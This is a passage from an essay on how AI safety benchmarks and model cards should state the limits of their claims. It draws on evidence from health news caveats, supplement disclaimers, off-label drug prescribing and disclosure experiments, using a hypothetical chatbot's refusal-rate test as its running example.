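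The grades also undermine the disclaimer. They run from Poor to Excellent, and a system gets "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system based on two smaller open models. If the reference system fails on 4% of prompts, a "Good" system fails on 2% to 6%. In MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, "Good" corresponds to "the minimum acceptable level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot. The standard definition of safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, so this comes close to the claim that the results page disclaims. The results page's phrase, "competitive level of safety", is better because it only compares systems. Calling the middle grade "Typical" would have made the disclaimer easier to believe.

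Scope statements also need to be kept up to date. On the version 1.0 page, the sentence on limitations mentions hazards that were missing from version 0.5, so readers can't tell from it which are still missing.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, scored 26 benchmarks on how well they protect users from unsupported conclusions. AILuminate came first, averaging 74 out of 100, but it scored only 51 for comprehensiveness, which concerns coverage. Some of the researchers had also worked on AILuminate, which is a reason to be cautious about its first place but not about its low coverage score. Ghosh and colleagues' paper includes a questionnaire with the answer "no" to whether AILuminate prominently states that it doesn't cover the full range of possible prompts.

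MLCommons also tries to control how other people report its results. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that states its overall grade to name the system, the language, the benchmark and its version, and the date it looked up the result. Ghosh and colleagues add that a company must present a tested system as untested if it gives the system new instructions, and that publishers must label results from old versions obsolete. These rules attach the tested conditions to the grade, but not the non-claim that a good grade doesn't mean the system is safe. Although the guidelines demand "clear and correct" statements, a company can follow their sample wording exactly and leave the non-claim out.

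### A statement for the chatbot

Taken together, these forms suggest five parts for a scope statement:

| Part | Question it answers | Where it is clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What do the authors assert, and about which cases? | Constraints on Generality |
| Tested conditions | What did they examine? | AILuminate's four dimensions |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the claim to hold elsewhere? | RFC 3552 |
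| Non-claims | Which tempting conclusions do they not draw? | Model cards |
| Extension | What evidence would widen the claim? | Parker's two linked statements |

The developer of the hypothetical chatbot in the earlier example could write the following, with some invented details about the test:

> In March we tested version 3 of our chatbot with the instructions and filters that customers receive. It refused 396 of 400 harmful requests sent as single questions (99%) and 70 of 100 sent after many harmless exchanges (70%). All the requests were in English, and nobody repeated or reworded a request after a refusal. We expect this version to refuse at least 95% of other people's single harmful questions in English on the same eight subjects, because the rate hardly varied between subjects or between the ten employees who wrote the questions. This prediction assumes that other people's wording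 makes no more difference than our employees' wording did, and that our graders can tell a refusal from a harmful answer. It is wrong if this version refuses fewer than 370 of 400 new questions of this kind. We make no prediction about long conversations, though a test in which users keep trying could support one. The results do not show that the chatbot is safe for any particular use, and they do not cover other languages, users who persist, other companies' products that contain the same model, or requests that look harmless, such as a request for a phishing email. A test with questions written by Swahili speakers could extend the claim to Swahili. The overall rate of 93.2% depends on our choice to send four single questions for every long conversation, so it is not an estimate of the rate in real use.

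The limit of 370 allows for chance. If the true refusal rate were 95%, the chatbot would refuse 380 of the 400 questions on average, and would refuse fewer than 370 in only about one in 100 such tests.

The dental practice that wants the chatbot to book appointments now knows that the 99% figure applies only if its patients write in English and ask about the same subjects. The makers of the companion app learn that the 70% figure doesn't cover teenagers who keep asking. A newspaper can still print "The model is safe", but it would now be contradicting the developer instead of just leaving something out, as it could before.

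Many authors would write only "results may not generalize". That sentence would be just as true if the chatbot had refused 5 of the 500 requests, or if the study were a crash test. It doesn't help the dental practice or the companion app's developers choose between the two figures, and no future test could prove it wrong. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay similarly contrast their sample statements with empty phrases such as "more research is needed".

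A full statement is too long for a headline or an advertisement, so the developer should also provide a short version: "In our March test, version 3 refused 99% of single harmful questions in English, but only 70% of those asked late in long conversations. These results do not show that it is safe."

### Words, foresight and excuses

The philosopher Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that speakers have little control over what their words mean, because meanings depend on things like a word's history and how a whole community uses it. If he is right, a developer can't fix the meaning of "safe" by defining it. Christiano's list of exclusions, for instance, didn't stop others from using "alignment" more broadly.

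However, a scope statement limits a claim rather than the meaning of a word. The chatbot's developer can explain what one set of results supports without anyone else changing how they speak. Similarly, readers can still look up what Christiano meant by "alignment", however others use the word. This reply works less well when the result is a single word, such as "Good", because readers bring their own meaning to it. A count of refusals leaves less room for that, provided the developer explains what counted as a refusal.

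A second objection is that authors can't foresee every misuse. The work of McGregor and colleagues supports this. They catalogued 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 possible remedies. They found something to add from nearly every benchmark they examined, so there are presumably more of both. Some of the 57 are faults in the benchmark itself, such as test questions that may already be in developers' training data, so no scope statement would fix them.

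Authors can predict the most common misuses, such as readers applying the results of an English test to other languages, or the results for one version to the next. McGregor and colleagues found that 16 of the 26 benchmarks had no safeguard against defining a task more broadly than the test covers. Standards bodies can help by supplying a minimum list, as RFC 3552 does for attacks. For chatbots, such a list could include other languages, longer conversations, persistent users, other products, later versions and harms outside the test.

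Authors can add newly discovered misuses to a scope statement, as Turner did when he attached disclaimers to his paper on power-seeking. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) recommends leaving room in the original statement for constraints that researchers may find later.

Such additions raise a third objection, that authors can use scope conditions to protect a claim from refutation. When a replication fails, Parker points out, the original authors can always find some difference between the two studies and argue that the new one wasn't a valid test. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2018), in *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication*, reply that authors can remove this ambiguity by specifying the constraints in the original article.

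Suppose a school sends the chatbot 400 new single questions in English on the same eight subjects, and it refuses only 340. The developer notices that most of the 60 failures involve spelling mistakes, and says the claim covered only correctly spelled questions. The original statement contains no such condition, so the prediction has failed. The developer may publish a narrower claim, but it needs a test with new questions. The school's questions can't be used as evidence for it because the developer got the condition from them, and someone who looks through 60 failures will usually find something that most of them have in common.

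Conditions that authors add late can still be correct. *Scope*, a chapter on research methods in social science, warns that scholars may turn to scope conditions when they are concerned about how well a theory fits the data, but it introduces the idea with a respectable example from physics, Hooke's law. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance it stretches,

F = kx,

where k is the spring's stiffness, but only up to a certain force. A physicist who suspects that someone has overstretched a spring can remove the weight and see whether it returns to its original length. She doesn't have to assume that every spring that disobeys the law is overstretched. The developer's condition about spelling passes the same test, since anyone can check a question's spelling before sending it. A condition such as "only for ordinary users" would fail if the developer decided who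 was ordinary by looking at which users got harmful answers.

Authors could also avoid refutation by stating very narrow conditions from the start. McGregor and colleagues note that any benchmark could get a high score from them by limiting its scope to what its prompts cover. Parker thinks authors face conflicting incentives, because a broad claim attracts more interest but a later study is more likely to contradict it. A developer who claimed only that the chatbot had refused 466 particular requests in March would not risk refutation, but the dental practice could not use that claim to predict anything about its own patients.

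## Whether scope statements restrain readers

The scope statement for the hypothetical chatbot is useful to the dental practice only if somebody there acts on it. First, the developer has to write it, other people have to pass it on, and the practice has to understand it. The evidence on writing such statements comes mostly from AI documents. Most of the evidence on the later stages comes from health news, food and supplement labels, and medicine, so extending it to AI requires care.

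### Do developers write them?

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models, with or without a model card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, of which 32,111 had a card. A program searched each card for keywords to determine which recommended sections its author had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
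|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Since more than half of the models had no card, only about 7% of all models had a limitations section. Users were more likely to see a card than these counts suggest, because the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Non-claims were rarer still. Only 11.6% of the limitations sections, or about 2% of all cards, contained a disclaimer, such as that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". Among the 100 most downloaded models, most limitations sections had one, which amounts to about a third of those models' cards. Some developers put warnings against misuse in the section on uses instead, so the true shares are somewhat higher. A keyword search can also miss a limit under an unusual heading, and it can't distinguish a useful limit from an empty one.

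Newer counts don't show a clear improvement. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) reports technical limitations for 16.7% of about 98,000 models. Its software recorded an intended use for none of them, so it probably missed some of what the cards contained. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 cards, found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. That result is better, but the sample is small and the category is broader.

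Writing a model card needn't take long. For an experiment, a member of Liang's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, averaging 40 minutes each. Finding out where a model fails may take much longer, and a developer who hasn't tested for limits has few to report.

Scientists and press officers also often leave out caveats. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found caveats in only about one in seven health press releases.

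### Do other people pass them on?

Journalists take much of their health news from press releases, so a limit stated in a press release may reach the public. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, using 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They focused on one limit, that observational studies usually can't prove causation.

The researchers assigned each press release at random to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested wording the headline and main claims to suit the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for an observational study. For another, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only an irrelevant synonym change. The press offices could refuse, and they accepted 59% of the suggested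 sentences. The researchers then checked 2,257 news stories based on the press releases.

A statement about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested one and in 10% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. When the press release that the office finally published included such a statement, 20% of stories did too, compared with fewer than 1% when it didn't.

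The second comparison is no longer randomized, because press offices that accept a caveat may differ from those that refuse one. But the first comparison was weak, because many press offices had already started adding such statements without being asked. About 17% of the press releases that got no suggestion contained a statement, compared with 40% of those that did. The suggestions therefore added statements to about 23% of press releases and 5% of stories, or roughly one story for every five press releases. This agrees with the 20% figure, although the 5% is uncertain.

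By this estimate, only one in five stories keeps the limit when the press release includes it, compared with almost none when the press release leaves it out. Language models can also drop limits when they summarize, so a scope statement can be lost at the press office, in the journalist's story or in a chatbot's summary.

Adams and colleagues found no sign that caution reduces publicity. Press releases attracted news coverage about as often with the suggested statements as without them (53% and 56%). An AI developer may have more to lose from caution, because a rival can win a sale with a bolder claim.

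### Do readers understand them?

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) had people read short science stories online in a series of experiments. In the first, 164 participants each read nine stories. Three had no caveat, three ended with a general caveat saying more research was needed, and three ended with a specific caveat that also gave a reason, such as that the study's task was very simple. Half the participants rated how confident the researchers were, from 0 to 100, and the other half rated how interesting the stories were.

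General caveats made the researchers seem less confident by about 14 points, and specific ones by about 19. Psychologists consider differences of this size (0.90 and 1.18 standard deviations) large. The caveats had no detectable effect on interest, and in a further experiment with 99 people, they didn't make the stories seem harder to understand.

Another experiment raises doubts about what the readers had understood. Bott and colleagues gave 99 people stories with nonsense caveats, which began with a phrase such as "One caveat to the findings" but then described something that didn't limit the findings. These caveats also lowered perceived confidence, by about 6 points or 0.21 standard deviations. The same material had no such effect when it began with a phrase like "In an exciting development", so readers were evidently responding in part to the word "caveat".

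Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if they fear that most readers won't follow it. That is reasonable if the aim is to make readers generally more cautious. A scope statement has to do more than that, because the dental practice and the companion app's developers need to know which refusal rate applies to them. If both learn only that the developer is cautious, the statement has failed. The difference of about 5 points between specific and general caveats suggests that content matters somewhat, though the specific ones were also longer.

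The experiments also tested caveats under favourable conditions. People always read the caveat just before the question, which was about the researchers' confidence rather than the readers' own beliefs.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked people about both the evidence and the benefit in its *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, which tested claims that products such as olive oil and green tea reduce the risk of a disease. Some labels had a disclaimer in words about the strength of the evidence, and others had a grade from A (strongest) to D (weakest). The table shows how two levels of disclaimer changed participants' average ratings of foods, compared with the same claim without a disclaimer. Participants rated the evidence from 1 to 5.

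| Disclaimer | Strength of the evidence | Likelihood that the food reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Words, level B | −0.83 | No significant change |
| Words, level C | −1.35 | No significant change |
| Grade B | No significant change | +0.92 |
| Grade C | −1.22 | +0.54 |

People who read disclaimers written out in words recognized that the evidence was weaker but expected the food to work just as well. A grade of C lowered readers' opinion of the evidence but raised their opinion of the food. They may have thought the grade rated the olive oil rather than the evidence, although the FDA's results don't establish this. Customers could misread AILuminate's "Good" grade in the same way.

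The grades did restrain readers in one respect. For foods, every grade except B tended to make people less likely to think the product also prevented diseases the claim didn't mention, and the effect was clear for C and D. The worded disclaimers had no significant effect on this. The disclaimer for the weakest evidence did lower people's expectations of the stated benefit, so wording can restrain readers if it is discouraging enough.

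Dietary supplements in the United States carry a disclaimer whose effect on consumers has been studied. A 1994 law requires makers who say that a supplement supports some function of the body to add that the FDA has not evaluated the statement, and that the product is "not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". The first part is a tested condition (here, the absence of a test), and the second is a non-claim. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of how consumers respond. According to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, people either didn't notice the disclaimer or said it didn't change their view of the product. In randomized tests, products with and without it got similar ratings. Many people still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it hadn't.

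In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly agreed that a government agency must approve products such as herbal remedies and weight-loss supplements for effectiveness before they go on sale. The survey is weaker evidence against the disclaimer than the randomized tests are, because people who trust supplements are more likely to buy them, regardless of the label.

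Two differences could explain why caveats worked for Bott's readers and failed for supplement shoppers. Bott's participants had to click through each story, including the caveat, while shoppers can ignore the small print. The news caveats were also about one study, but the supplement disclaimer is the same on every bottle, so it can't help shoppers choose between products. A developer who wrote "results may not generalize" in every report would probably teach customers to skip it.

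Authors may also worry that admitting limits will make readers trust them less. Gustafson and Rice examined 48 experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* and found that most of the negative effects, such as lower credibility, came from telling people that scientists disagree. A developer who states the conditions of a test is admitting a different kind of uncertainty, so this worry seems exaggerated.

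### Do readers act on them?

Liang's team added new model cards to 42 models and compared their downloads in the three weeks before and after with downloads of 92 similar models that still had little or no documentation. Average weekly downloads rose by 29% for a batch of 16 models (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). For the other 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. The researchers think the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect on these 26 models.

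These mixed results suggest that a detailed card at least doesn't drive users away. They can't show whether anyone heeded the limits, because download counts don't distinguish intended uses from those the card warns against.

Medicine has better records of what people do after reading a stated limit. In the United States, a prescription drug's label lists its FDA-approved uses, and prescribing it for anything else is called off-label. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used a nationally representative 2001 survey to estimate that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs was off-label, or about 150 million instances of a doctor naming a drug for a patient's condition. Of these, 73% had little or no scientific support (95% confidence interval 61% to 84%), so poorly supported off-label use made up about 15% of all use of these drugs.

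The averages combine drugs that differ widely. The share was 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug. According to a summary by AHRQ, a US government health research agency, only 4% of the off-label use of psychiatric drugs had strong support, while off-label use of diabetes drugs was more often well supported than not.

More recent figures cover particular drugs or groups of patients and vary even more. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, estimated from a national survey that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, at least 85% of them for other conditions, mainly insomnia. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population* found off-label shares among children ranging from 3.3% in one Italian study outside hospitals to 94% in an Irish intensive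 care unit for newborns.

The FDA restricts what a drug's maker may claim in its marketing, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, for a use the label doesn't cover. Off-label prescribing is therefore poor evidence that the label has failed to serve its legal purpose. It shows that limiting the maker's claims leaves other people a lot of freedom to decide how to use the product. Model cards leave at least as much freedom, unless a contract or licence forbids the out-of-scope use.

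Doctors also often have good reasons to go beyond the label, such as when there is no approved treatment or the approved ones have failed. Companies have usually left children and pregnant women out of trials, so a doctor who kept to labels would often have nothing to offer them. *Recommendations on Off-Label Drug Use in Pediatric Guidelines* found that 523 of 605 recommendations about off-label uses in guidelines on treating children favoured the use. But the evidence was often thin. Where the guidelines graded it on a common four-level scale, about 89% of the grades were in the two lowest levels.

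Such judgements can go badly wrong. Kadiyala and colleagues give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which the FDA had approved for symptoms of the menopause. Doctors prescribed it to prevent heart disease because women who took it seemed to get the disease less often. A randomized trial then found that the therapy increased the risk of both heart disease and breast cancer.

Some doctors don't know which uses of a drug the FDA has approved. In a national survey reported by American Medical News (2009), doctors correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time. A doctor who doesn't know that a use is off-label can't weigh the lack of evidence for it. A more prominent statement of the limits might help these doctors, as it might have helped the buyers of Windows 2000. It would not change the prescription of a doctor who knows the label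 and has no better drug.

Labels can also stay narrow for commercial reasons. Kadiyala and colleagues put the typical cost of a trial for FDA approval at $19 million. They estimate that Americans spent about $195 million on trazodone for insomnia in 2019. Its makers have little reason to pay for a trial, because a bad result would cost them sales they already have. Professional guidelines and reviews still disagree on whether the drug helps people sleep. An AI developer could be in the same position if customers were already using its chatbot in Swahili. A scope statement can specify what test would extend a claim, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to run that test.

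None of these figures shows how doctors would prescribe if labels didn't list approved uses. The 79% rate of on-label use in 2001 doesn't prove that labels work, since doctors have other reasons to prescribe a drug for the condition its maker tested it for.

### When a disclaimer makes things worse

A statement of limits could also do harm by changing how its author behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment on this in 2005. Estimators saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, guessed the total value of the coins, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jar up close and sent the estimators suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate, and others if it was too high.

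Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know how they were paid, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but the additional discount was less than $3, too little to offset the extra $4. They earned less than estimators who didn't know. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they expected to be discounted, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned.

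The experiment gives reason for caution about disclaimers, but it differs from a scope statement in two ways. First, its advisers gained directly from misleading the estimators, which is true of some sellers but not of most researchers. Second, the disclosure told estimators that the advice might be too high, but not by how much. A scope statement that gives refusal rates of 99% and 70% and explains how the developer measured them leaves readers less to guess. A vague disclaimer from a seller resembles the experiment much more closely.

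If adding a disclaimer makes authors feel free to exaggerate, their headlines should get bolder. The trial by Adams and colleagues is a weak test of this. When the researchers suggested only a statement about cause and effect, 52% of news headlines matched the evidence, the same as in the control group. But outside researchers wrote those statements and newspaper staff wrote the headlines, so no one involved had much reason to feel that their own disclaimer excused exaggeration.

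*A content analysis of marketing on the packages of dietary supplements* (Hua, Granger and colleagues, 2021) found that weight-loss and muscle-building products with FDA disclaimers and warnings displayed more marketing claims on average. This correlation doesn't show that disclaimers affect marketing, because the law requires the disclaimer on packages that make certain health claims. Packages with more claims would therefore be more likely to have it even if it had no effect.

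Another objection is that a disclaimer lets authors shift the blame to readers while leaving the broad claim in the headline. Hua and colleagues never found the FDA disclaimer on the front of a package. The trade magazine MM+M reports that many consumers in the studies Kesselheim's team reviewed dismissed it as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". They may have had a point, because a disclaimer can help the seller in court even if most buyers don't notice it. According to an article published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, American courts are unwilling to let customers sue over a label if their argument ignores its context, especially its disclaimers.

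The chatbot's developer could use its scope statement in the same way. Suppose the developer advertises "a safe companion for teenagers" and mentions on page 12 of a report that it never tested the chatbot with users who persist. If a persistent teenager then gets a harmful answer, the developer can point to page 12 and shift responsibility to a family that never saw it. The family might have been better off with no scope statement, because the developer would then have had to defend the advertisement.

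The reply is that the developer should limit the headline too, and the trial by Adams and colleagues offers some support. In the group that got suggestions for both a better headline and main claim and an added sentence, 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% to 52% in the other three groups. The trial was too small to test such combinations reliably, and oddly, suggesting a better headline and main claim had no effect without the added sentence. But when the researchers compared the press releases as published, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence if the press release's headline did, and only 32% if it didn't. This is a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because journalists work from the press release.

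A headline can stay within its stated limits and still mislead. Supplement makers may not state that a product prevents a disease, so they print phrases such as "Heart Health". In a survey experiment, *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, researchers showed people a label for a fictional supplement called "Viadin H". Nearly twice as many people thought it would prevent a heart attack if the label said "Heart Health" or "Supports Heart Function". The survey measured what people believed, not what they bought, but the chatbot's developer could use the same method to check its advertisement before publication. It could show the advertisement to a few hundred parents and ask whether the company had tested the chatbot with teenagers who keep asking. If many of them answered yes, the advertisement would need rewriting, even if page 12 was accurate.
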